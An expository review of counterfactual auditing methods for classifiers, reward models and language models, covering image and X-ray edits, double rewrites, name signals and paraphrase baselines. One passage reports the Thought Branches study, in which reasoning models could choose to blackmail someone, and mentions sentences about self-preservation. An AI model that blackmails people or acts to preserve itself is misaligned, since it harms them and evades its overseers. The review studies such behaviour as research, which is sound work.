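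In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edited photographs to audit a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. They represented each photograph as a list of numbers computed by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A public dictionary provided 6,144 directions in which those numbers can move, each meant to capture one visual concept. They moved the numbers along one direction at a time, used a diffusion model to generate the edited images, and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. They included an edit only if a check confirmed that the intended concept had changed.

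Changes to the car itself ranked highest, as they should. They were followed by rail tracks, with 40 verified changes of answer, and graffiti, which earlier researchers had found to be a spurious feature of freight cars. The edited pictures also showed that a program had given two of the directions names that would have misled an auditor. The "bin" direction changed the body of the car, so the classifier was right to respond to it. The "tracks" direction represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general.

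Retraining the classifier using these edits raised its average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. The shortcut was therefore real but had lowered accuracy only slightly.

Generative edits may also change a classifier's answer through faint pixel patterns that no person would notice. An earlier version of the method, described in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), guarded against this with a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first. A changed answer counted only if both classifiers gave the new one, since a pattern that fools one network by accident is unlikely to fool the other. On artificial images of grey squares, 17.5% of the edits met this standard. But because the second classifier imitates the first, it probably shares its shortcuts, so their agreement can't show that the edit changed the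 right feature or left the correct label alone.

Other methods search for an edit instead of choosing one in advance. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) starts from a photograph and searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer. A penalty keeps the result close to the original, and a mask restores the original wherever the change is slight, so most of the picture stays fixed. Like *iFlip* for text, the method selects edits that change the answer. Such searches are a good way to find features the classifier may rely on. To measure that reliance, the auditor has to choose the edit first and apply it to every image, whether or not the classifier's answer changes.

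### A chest X-ray audit

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, chose the edit first. They audited classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The suspect feature was the view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. The beam usually enters through the back if the patient can stand, and it enters through the front if the patient is too ill to get up. The view can therefore predict illness, but changing it doesn't cause an effusion.

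The audit had four steps:

1. From a public collection called NIH-14, Xing and colleagues drew ten training sets of roughly 5,000 to 5,900 images, with an increasingly strong link between view and effusion. In the first set, 9.9% of the front-entry images and 17.9% of the back-entry images showed effusion. In the last, the figures were 0.6% and 81.0%.
2. For each set, they trained a standard image classifier five times, holding out different patients for testing each time.
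3. Their generator, RadCF, redrew every test image from the opposite view. Given the patient's recorded view, sex, age and diagnosis, it worked back to the noise behind the image, switched only the view, and redrew the image from the same noise.
4. They compared each classifier's answers on the original, the view-changed image and a control image. The controls were originals that they had mirrored, slightly shifted or distorted, or recoloured without using the generator.

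The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the answer differs, rose from 11% in the first set to 47% in the last. The rise was almost steady, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the strength of the link and the flip rate. Meanwhile, the classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with effusion a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

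Xing and colleagues conclude that the edits revealed a shortcut that ordinary scores don't reveal when the test data share the bias. The rising flip rate supports the claim that the edits revealed a shortcut, but the AUC figures are a poor illustration of the claim about ordinary scores. If the test images had been as biased as the last training set, a classifier that used only the view would have had an AUC of about 0.96. Instead, the AUC fell as the bias grew, which suggests that the link was weaker in the test images. The fall was itself a warning sign, though a developer who had trained only the most biased classifier would have had no other AUC to compare.

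### What the control images rule out

The flip rate on the control images stayed flat across all ten sets. This rules out the possibility that the more biased classifiers were simply more likely to change their predictions after any disturbance.

The controls never went through the generator, so they can't rule out that the classifiers were reacting to traces it left in the edited images. Xiao and colleagues made both of the sets they compared by pasting. The equivalent here would be to have RadCF redraw each X-ray without changing the view, much as a tester might paraphrase a text. Xing and colleagues made such images, but used them to score the generator and not as controls for the classifiers. Even so, generator traces are unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the same generator made the edits for all ten sets and only the strength of the link was meant to vary. They could explain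 part of the 11% at the low end, though that set also had some bias, since effusion was nearly twice as common in one view as in the other.

Some of those flips may even have been correct. Xing and colleagues checked RadCF's edits with separate classifiers that predict view, sex, age and diagnosis from an image. After view edits, the predictions matched the requested view in 99.6% of images and the original sex in 94.8%, but the original diagnosis in only 72.6%. The effusion classifier also makes mistakes on unedited images, so the edits did not cause every mismatch. But its predictions matched the original diagnosis more often after edits to sex (80.7%) or age (82.7%). Changing the view therefore probably also changed how the fluid looked in some images, and if a classifier used only the fluid, a change in its prediction might have been correct.

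The results of these checks depend heavily on which classifier is used. When Xing and colleagues used six other classifiers to check RadCF's attempts to add or remove effusion, the success rate on the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The six ranked the generators in largely the same order, so these classifiers are more useful for comparing generators than for measuring how often an edit worked.

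### Why training and audit need different generators

Xing and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut by adding view-changed images to the training data. They compared this with two common remedies, duplicating the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and adding randomly altered copies. These are the results for the strongest link between view and effusion:

| Added to the training data | AUC, real images | AUC, view-changed images | Flip rate |
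|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% |
| Duplicates of rare combinations | 0.734 | 0.581 | 46.8% |
| Cropped, rotated or recoloured copies | 0.714 | 0.528 | 65.5% |
| View-changed images | 0.712 | 0.683 | 11.5% |

Without any remedy, the flip rate was 59%, compared with 47% at the same setting in the first experiment. The standard deviation across the five training runs was about 20 points, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop to 11.5% is too large for that variation to explain.

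Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF to make the training images and a separately adapted version to make the audit images. The audit result would have meant much less if the same generator had made both. Suppose a generator leaves a faint grid in every image it draws. A classifier trained on those images could learn to ignore the view whenever it detects the grid, but still rely on the view in real X-rays. It would pass an audit that used the same generator, because every edited image would have the grid.

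That was a sensible precaution, but the two versions share a basic design and may leave similar traces. The results on real images are also much weaker. Classifiers trained with view-changed images had an AUC of 0.712, barely above the 0.703 without a remedy and below the 0.734 from duplicating rare cases. Real X-rays of the same patients from both directions, taken close together in time, would be a better test of whether the classifiers had stopped relying on the view.

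## When an edit changes more than the intended feature

Editing one feature can alter others. When Xing and colleagues changed the view in X-rays, they probably also changed the fluid in some of them. An edit can also change the right answer or produce an input that would never occur in use. Sometimes the extra changes are natural consequences of the intended one, and the auditor has to decide whether they belong in the test.

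### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

An off-target change is anything an edit alters besides the feature under test. Language models make many of them. If a tester asks GPT-4o to turn a positive review into a negative one, it usually corrects the spelling too. Xiao and colleagues dealt with the flaws of pasted photographs by comparing pasted images only with each other. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text.

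They audited reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number for the quality of the response. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots, so if a reward model overpays for length, the chatbot may learn to ramble. The quantity that Reber and colleagues wanted was the average treatment effect of a feature on the reward:

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

R is the reward and X is the prompt. Y(1) and Y(0) are otherwise identical versions of the response, with and without the feature.

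The naive estimate of a feature's effect on reward is the average reward of the responses that have the feature minus the average reward of those that lack it. This estimate is biased when the feature is correlated with something else that affects the reward. For example, if the negative reviews in a collection also have more typos, the estimated effect of sentiment includes the penalty for typos.

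The other two estimates use rewrites. Re(y, 1) is a language model's rewrite of response y to have the feature, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite to lack it. (The prompt stays the same, so the formulas leave it out.)

| Estimate | If the original has the feature | If the original lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

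Averaging over all responses gives the average treatment effect. An auditor can also average over only the responses that have the feature, which gives the effect of removing it, or over only those that lack it, which gives the effect of adding it. Reber and colleagues found that these effects can differ substantially.

To see what the second rewrite does, suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a positive tone and 1 point for having no typos, so the true effect of tone is 2. The original response has a positive tone but contains typos.

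| | Rewriter always fixes typos | Rewriter fixes typos only when making text positive |
|---|---|---|
| Original (positive, typos) | 2 | 2 |
| Rewritten as negative | 1 | 0 |
| Rewritten back as positive | 3 | 3 |
| Single-rewrite effect | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Double-rewrite effect | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

In the first column, the single rewrite understates the effect of tone because the negative version gained a point for its clean spelling. The double rewrite compares two clean texts and gives the right answer. In the second column, the single rewrite happens to give the right answer, but the double rewrite's estimate of tone also includes the effect of correcting typos, because the negative version still has its typos and the second positive version doesn't.

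Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that the off-target changes follow the same distribution in both rewrite directions, though they can vary from one rewrite to the next. This assumption is true in the first column and false in the second.

The other assumption is that the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the off-target changes and another that depends on everything else. Suppose instead that the reward model gives 2 points for a positive tone only when the text has no typos. Changing the tone of a response full of typos would then have no effect. But the rewriter also fixes the typos, so the double rewrite would give an estimated effect of 2. In general, the double rewrite measures how the reward model responds to text written by the rewriter.

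### How well the double rewrite works

Reber and colleagues tested the estimates where they had a good idea of the right answer. They added typos only to IMDb film reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel shouldn't affect the reward, so a good estimate would be close to zero. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o made it begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is −2.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

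They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which they expected to be very small. They resampled the reviews so that the share of long ones rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate changed greatly as the correlation between length and sentiment grew. Both rewrite estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite one drifted downwards. They found a similar pattern for the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM when they correlated helpfulness with complexity in 5,148 responses.

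In the last two experiments, then, most of the improvement came from the first rewrite. The second rewrite made a large difference in the typo experiment, where the researchers had deliberately added a flaw that GPT-4o is known to correct.

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates than the double rewrite for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement. One developer built a reward model to reduce several of an earlier model's biases, including length bias. The new model improved less on length than it had seemed to, according to the double-rewrite estimates, which also indicate that it may have started to penalise complexity.

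The methods disagree, and nobody knows the true effects for these models, so the results can't establish which method is right. But a few published examples make the explanation plausible. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from an internet forum, with ArmoRM's score for each version. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but on these the estimated effect of length is 0.014 by the naive method, 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. One answer about video games, written without capital letters, rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o made it longer. When GPT-4o made it shorter again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain probably came from tidier writing.

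The method is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Auditors can also repeat the typo experiment to check whether the errors cancel. They create a correlation between the feature and a suspected off-target change, then see whether the estimate moves. This check works only for side effects the auditors have thought of.

### Edits that change the right answer

In another published example, GPT-4o made a response negative by changing "is able to" to "is unable to" in a statement about what a criminal justice degree can do for a student. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The rewritten response is false, so a good reward model should give it a lower score. An auditor who assumed that only the tone had changed would conclude that ArmoRM penalizes negativity.

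A second rewrite doesn't help, because GPT-4o restored the true claim when it made the text positive again, and the score returned to 0.109. The falsehood appeared in only one direction, which violates the first assumption of the double rewrite. The paper prints ten such sentiment edits, and this response accounts for about a third of their combined double-rewrite effect.

The remedy is to have someone judge the edited text without seeing the original. When people checked 100 of UNMASK's edits, for example, 94 had kept their label. If the right answer has changed, the auditor can discard the pair or keep it with a new expected response. Keeping it is often better, because the pair can then show whether the model wrongly repeats its old answer.

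Discarding pairs also changes what the test covers. An opinionated review can switch from praise to complaint without becoming false, but a list of popular vegetables can't. If the auditor discards all the factual texts, the result applies only to opinionated ones.

### Inputs that the model would never meet

Some texts don't have the feature that the auditor wants to reverse. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. In the resulting text, the question was whether the user wanted the clothes "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". How a reward model scores that sentence is poor evidence of how it scores sentences people write. Reber and colleagues inspected samples for this problem and advise using only data in which the feature is consistently well defined.

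Strange inputs can understate a model's reliance on a feature as well as exaggerate it. *Thought Branches* (2025) found understated effects in language models that write out their reasoning before they act. In scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, the researchers replaced a sentence in its reasoning, let it continue, and recorded how often it did so. Sentences that they wrote by hand, took from another model or moved from a different context had effects close to zero. The model often ignored them or quickly returned to its earlier plan. Replacements that the model had generated at that point changed its plan more often.

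A tester who used only handwritten sentences might therefore have concluded that the reasoning barely influences the decision. But a good edit can also have a small effect. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect whichever method the researchers used.

Their remedy was resampling, or letting the model generate alternatives at the point of the edit. The equivalent for photographs would be to choose backgrounds where the object could plausibly be. But a replacement sentence that fits its context may differ from the original in several ways, so the tester again has to worry about off-target changes.

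Auditors also shouldn't remove every unusual combination. A cow on a beach is rare but possible, and the test is meant to show how the model handles it. They should remove images where the cow has a thin green rim left over from its original meadow, because no camera would record one.

### Total and direct effects

Suppose a short answer contains two useful facts, and a longer version contains five. A reward model gives 1 point per fact and nothing for length itself, so the longer answer scores 3 points higher. An auditor who wants to know the effect of length could reasonably report either 3 points or 0.

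The first figure is the total effect, which includes everything that changes as a result of the longer answer. The second is a direct effect. To measure it, the auditor keeps the number of facts at two and adds only padding. Facts are a mediator here, meaning a variable through which the feature affects the output. Let f(t, m) be the output when the feature has value t and the mediator has value m, and let M(t) be the value the mediator would take by itself when the feature is t. Averaged over inputs, the possible effects are:

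| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | f(1, M(1)) − f(0, M(0)) | 3 |
| Controlled direct | f(1, m) − f(0, m), for a chosen m | 0 |
| Natural direct | f(1, M(0)) − f(0, M(0)) | 0 |
| Natural indirect | f(0, M(1)) − f(0, M(0)) | 3 |

Leeb and colleagues point out that holding a mediator fixed is wrong when the question concerns the total effect. A developer needs the total effect to predict how scores will change when a chatbot writes longer answers, but needs the direct effect if the worry is that the chatbot will learn to pad them.

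A rewriting instruction should specify whether the auditor wants the direct or the total effect. "Change nothing else" is meant to isolate the direct effect, but the rewriter may change other features anyway. If it adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, the double rewrite won't cancel the difference in facts, so the estimate will be closer to a total effect than the auditor intended.

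*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) deliberately includes changes to other features. The method changes a protected attribute in a record, then uses a language model to alter any other features that the change would affect. The fairness score is the average size of the total effect on the classifier's prediction, and zero means perfect counterfactual fairness.

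They give the language model no causal rules, so its edits depend on what it has learned about the effects of, say, being a woman. If it associates women with lower pay, it may lower the salary in every record it changes from male to female. The score would then depend on both the classifier and the language model's stereotypes.

A compromise is to decide separately about each path by which a feature can affect the outcome. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes this approach, called path-specific effects, using race as the example. The analyst switches race on a causal diagram, follows its effects along every path, and separates the paths that seem fair from those that don't. For example, past discrimination may have kept an applicant from gaining qualifications, and an employer may also reject the applicant because of their race. Holding qualifications fixed tests only for the employer's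 discrimination.

### What a name signals

Social scientists tested employers with edited texts long before anyone tested language models this way. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They assigned the names at random, and CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. An auditor can run the same test on a hiring model by changing only the name on each CV.

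Changing the name is a small edit, but readers can infer several things from a name. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that any change to a feature expressed in language also changes the words that carry it. Names go in and out of fashion, so most American readers would probably guess that Joan is older than Harper. A model that treats the two names differently may be responding to age.

Class is a more serious problem for tests of racial discrimination. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York birth records to choose first names given mostly by Black mothers or mostly by white mothers. DaQuan and Jabari indicate race about equally well, since 91.8% of children named DaQuan and 92.1% of children named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

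Gaddis then asked 7,881 people what race or ethnicity they associated with such names. This is how often their answers matched the birth records:

| First names | Least educated quarter of names | Middle half | Most educated quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black | 91.8% | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Mostly white | 64.0% | 73.2% | 75.7% |

People also recognised more of the Black first names when a typically Black surname followed (82.5%) than when a typically white one did (66.5%).

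These differences in recognition can distort an audit even if class has no effect on the decision. Suppose that reading a name as Black lowers an applicant's chance of a callback by 10 percentage points, and that readers who don't recognise the name as Black treat it as white. A name that 92% of readers recognise will produce a gap of 9.2 points, while one that 60% recognise will produce a gap of 6. Gaddis suggests that weak signals might help explain why audits disagree. One study that combined generic or white first names with Black surnames found no discrimination, although it also differed from the others in other respects.

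Gaddis measured whether people recognised race and didn't ask what they assumed about class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their experiment, but later studies have found that Black names do evoke beliefs about class. The safest remedy is to use many names for each group, chosen from families with different levels of education, and to compare names within each group as well as between groups. If a hiring model treats DaQuan and Jabari as differently as DaQuan and Jake, race alone is unlikely to explain its answers. The auditor can also prompt the model beforehand to list associations with each name, though the list may not match the associations that influence its decisions.

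### Whether race or sex can change by itself

Some critics think better names can't solve the problem. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the idea that discrimination is the effect of changing race while everything else about a person stays the same. She accepts that researchers can change a name or a skin colour, but objects that these are only signs of race. She defends the social constructivist view that racial categories are the product of historical practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law. If race also shapes how people interpret someone's other traits, two applicants can't differ in race alone.

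*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a similar argument about causal diagrams. It argues that social patterns, such as the link between sex and career goals, are part of what sex means in a society, just as beliefs and practices are part of belonging to a religion. A diagram with an arrow from sex to career goals implies instead that an analyst could remove the arrow and leave sex unchanged. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) describes the same objection to the standard legal question of whether an employer would have acted differently if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

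*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) shows how this affects a test. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black and a white arrestee, both with clean records. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the Black arrestee's clean record is more surprising. Or suppose that police arrested both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may expect to find the Black arrestee there but not the white one. Matching the files on prior record or place of arrest therefore makes the arrestees differ in how surprising that fact is to the prosecutor.

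This also complicates the usual advice to hold class fixed. If beliefs about class are part of how people perceive race, an auditor who removes them also removes part of the effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers have to make a moral decision about which similarities should entitle people to equal treatment. They want researchers to state and defend their assumptions about race and fairness, but they don't claim that empirical tests of discrimination are impossible.

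Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that an audit only needs to change a signal that normally tracks race, not anyone's race itself. He compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. A researcher can tell buyers that a genuine painting is a forgery and see what they offer, although nobody can turn a forgery into an original. The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

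This reply seems right for an audit of a hiring model. The model has only the text, so the auditor can measure the effect of changing the signal. But Weinberger's argument requires names that differ only in what they convey about race, and Gaddis's results show how hard such names are to find. An auditor who can't find them can still report that the model treats the names differently, without claiming to know how much of the difference is due to race.

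Weinberger accepts that the critics are right about some cases. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, which suggests discrimination by sex, but a woman married to a woman would also have been fired, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. An auditor has to choose between the same two comparisons when a male applicant's CV mentions his husband. Changing "John" to "Joan" makes a gay applicant straight unless "husband" also becomes "wife", and measuring the model can't settle which edit is right.

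## Measuring the effect and choosing a comparison

The auditor runs the model on both inputs in each edited pair and compares the outputs. The verdict depends on how the auditor measures the change and what they compare it with. For example, a model might give a different diagnosis for 15% of patients when only their gender changes, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many diagnoses change after an edit unrelated to gender.

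### Ways to measure a change

Let yᵢ be the model's answer to the i-th original input and yᵢ′ its answer to the edited input. Many models also assign a probability to each possible answer. Let pᵢ and pᵢ′ be the probabilities of one chosen answer, such as "admit the patient", and let Pᵢ and Pᵢ′ be the probability distributions over all possible answers.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
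| Flip rate | Share of pairs with yᵢ ≠ yᵢ′ | Direction, and shifts too small to change the answer |
| Mean change | Average of pᵢ′ − pᵢ | Shifts in opposite directions, which cancel |
| Mean absolute change | Average size of pᵢ′ − pᵢ, ignoring the sign | Direction |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Average of ½KL(Pᵢ‖Mᵢ) + ½KL(Pᵢ′‖Mᵢ), where Mᵢ = ½(Pᵢ + Pᵢ′) | Direction |
| Signed regression coefficient | β in Δᵢ = β·dᵢ + εᵢ | Effects whose direction varies between inputs |

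KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)], summed over the possible answers k. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability in both.

The flip rate and the divergence can rank the same two changes differently. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same and the divergence is 0.021. If it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.007, because a ten-point change produces a smaller divergence near the middle of the scale. The divergence also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

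In the regression, dᵢ is the direction of the edit and Δᵢ is the resulting change in output, often measured in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Suppose a model classifies biographies as those of professors or nurses. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowers the log-odds of "professor" by 0.5, and changing the subject from a woman to a man raises them by 0.5. If half the original biographies are of men and half are of women, the mean change is zero. But if dᵢ is +1 for changes to a woman and −1 for changes to a man, β equals the average of dᵢΔᵢ, −0.5.

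Some auditors divide the mean change by its standard deviation to get a standardised effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that answer surveys in place of people, explains that a model that shifts every answer by about the same tiny amount gets a large standardised effect, because the shifts hardly vary.

### Effects that cancel

Coding the direction of the edit doesn't help when the same edit raises the model's output in some cases and lowers it in others. Suppose that changing a patient from a man to a woman raises the probability of "admit" by 0.2 for abdominal pain and lowers it by 0.2 for chest pain. If half of the cases are of each kind, the mean change and β are both 0, but the mean absolute change is 0.2. An auditor who reported only the average treatment effect would conclude that gender makes no difference, although it changes the prediction for every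 patient.

The mean absolute change has the opposite fault, because random variation adds to it instead of canceling out. If a model outputs "admit" half of the time whatever the patient's gender, and the auditor estimates each probability from ten runs, chance alone produces a mean absolute change of about 0.18, nearly as large as the real effect in the example. The flip rate and the divergence between sampled answers have the same problem. Each of these measures needs to be compared with the value it would have if the feature had no effect.

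### The paraphrase as a baseline

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues argue that the comparison has to cover more than random variation. Like changing the name on a CV, editing a patient's gender also changes the words, which can affect the model for reasons unrelated to gender. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with the particular way of making it. A drug trial has the same problem when the drug is injected, so the control group gets an injection without the drug.

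Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase as the equivalent of that injection. For each edited text, a language model paraphrases the original while changing about the same share of its tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. In one patient's message, a gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache". The quantity of interest is the difference

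Dᵢ = d(original, edited) − d(original, paraphrase)

where d is a measure of change such as the divergence. If the average of Dᵢ is clearly above zero, the model responds more to the edit than to an ordinary rewording.

The comparison edit needs to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because more rewording flips more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a full rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless.

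### Seven questions out of 919

Yang and colleagues first tried this on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They removed questions where gender was clinically relevant and those that weren't about diagnosis, which left 919. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 137 of them (14.9%) when the gender terms were swapped and on 130 (14.1%) after a matched paraphrase.

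If the two rates came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.149 × 0.851/919 + 0.141 × 0.859/919) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points, twice the observed gap of 0.8. But the samples aren't independent, because both edits were made to the same questions. A question on which the model is nearly undecided may flip under either edit, and such a question tells us nothing about which edit has the larger effect. Only questions that flip under one edit and not the other do. Suppose that 60 questions flipped under both, leaving 77 that flipped only under the gender swap and 70 only under the paraphrase. The standard error is then about √(77 + 70)/919, or 1.3 points.

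The paper's paired test keeps this information. It repeatedly draws 919 questions at random with replacement, keeps both results for each question together, and recalculates the gap. The one-sided p-value was 0.27, close to what the invented split of 77 and 70 would give.

A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, flipped less often but showed a clearer difference between gender swaps (7.4%) and paraphrases (6.0%), with a p-value of 0.038. The test on the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave a p-value of 0.016. Yang and colleagues take this as a modest gender effect, but the evidence is weak because the experiment included four tests. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and neither result would be significant.

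### Old findings with a new comparison

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reported that changes in gender and writing style affected language models' triage decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two Llama 3.1 models with 100 patient descriptions. They tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe", and making the language more colourful. The models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. With five measures of change, this gave 120 tests.

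Only five were significant after correction. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and they covered two of the three decisions, measured in several ways. On the decision about managing at home, colourful language flipped answers 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. No gender edit had a significant effect on any measure.

The gender results are more convincing than the style results. For gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases were within half a percentage point of the intended edit length. Style edits often rewrote more than half of the text, and most of their paraphrases changed less. Some paraphrases also changed more than the wording. The patient with the aching arms wrote casually and ended with "Should I be worried?!" The long paraphrase made this formal, added that the ache was not a sharp stab, and asked whether it was urgent. A paraphrase that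 changes both the tone and the symptoms is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of tone, because it can hide that effect.

The MedPerturb team used a different comparison in a later, larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They tested five models on 6,232 versions of clinical cases and had ten physicians judge a subset. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points. To exclude edits that had changed the medical facts, the team then kept only cases where the majority of physicians made the same recommendation for both versions. On these, the models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way partly explains the physicians' stability, but not the models' losses.

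The two studies are compatible. A model could be less stable than a physician under any rewording and still be no more sensitive to gender than to other words. Gourabathina and colleagues made no matched paraphrases, so their results can't distinguish sensitivity to gender from sensitivity to rewording in general.

### Race and pain treatment

*Q-Pain* (2021) introduced a set of pain cases with blanks for the patient's race and gender. It found that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, was more likely to refuse pain medication to some groups, especially Asian men, than to others. It compared eight groups in all 28 possible pairs, and seven of the differences were significant.

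Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found five significant differences between groups. They then paraphrased the cases without changing the patient, and 18 of the 28 paraphrase comparisons were significant. Four of the five group differences had a corresponding significant paraphrase effect. Small changes of wording can therefore move GPT-2's probabilities as reliably as a change of race can, though two significant effects can still differ greatly in size.

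A second analysis estimated how much changing the patient from a white man to an Asian man shifted the log-odds of treatment. The shift was −0.087 and highly significant when compared with a version that began with an irrelevant sentence, but −0.004 when compared with a matched paraphrase. None of the comparisons was significant for two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024) had also tested eight newer models on these cases, and according to Yang and colleagues it found no significant overall bias.

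### A small bias that survives the baseline

The same method does find gender bias elsewhere. Yang and colleagues gave the two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and swapped the gendered words. Changing a biography to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, with p-values far below one in a billion.

Yet the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of the larger model's answers than the paraphrase did. The models were nearly always certain, and a shift of −0.5, which would lower a probability of 50% to 38%, hardly changes one of 99.99%. An auditor who looked only at flips could easily have missed the bias, and on a smaller set of 1,724 biographies the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant. The bias makes little difference when a model sorts clear-cut biographies, but the same shift could decide many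 cases if the model had to choose between similar candidates.

Yang and colleagues also ran simulations in which they controlled the true effect. The divergence detected moderate effects far more often than the flip rate did, partly because the researchers calculated the divergence from exact probabilities and the flip rate from randomly drawn answers. The flip rate was also nearly useless when the model gave almost everyone the same answer. In the triage experiment, for example, the smaller Llama model recommended a test or referral for 99 of the 100 patients.

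### What a result inside the baseline leaves open

A result that doesn't exceed the baseline doesn't prove that the feature has no effect. With a standard error of 1.3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the MedQA gap runs from about −1.8 to +3.3 points, so the result is compatible with a gender swap flipping three more answers per hundred than a paraphrase does. Yang and colleagues themselves describe such results as indistinguishable from the baseline. They did check that the method can detect a very strong effect, but this check doesn't show whether it can detect a subtle one. When they asked the Llama models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87% and 96% of the answers, far more than paraphrasing did.

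Comparing only the size of the changes can hide a consistent direction. Suppose describing an applicant as Black raises the log-odds of approval by 1 in every case, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the cases and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The changes are equally large, so the excess over the paraphrase baseline is zero, even though only the change of race favours one group.

On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, Yang and colleagues found that describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic contrasts had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. But they used only measures that ignore direction for this comparison, so the result doesn't rule out a systematic preference. It would have been better to test whether the average signed change differs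 from that of the paraphrases.

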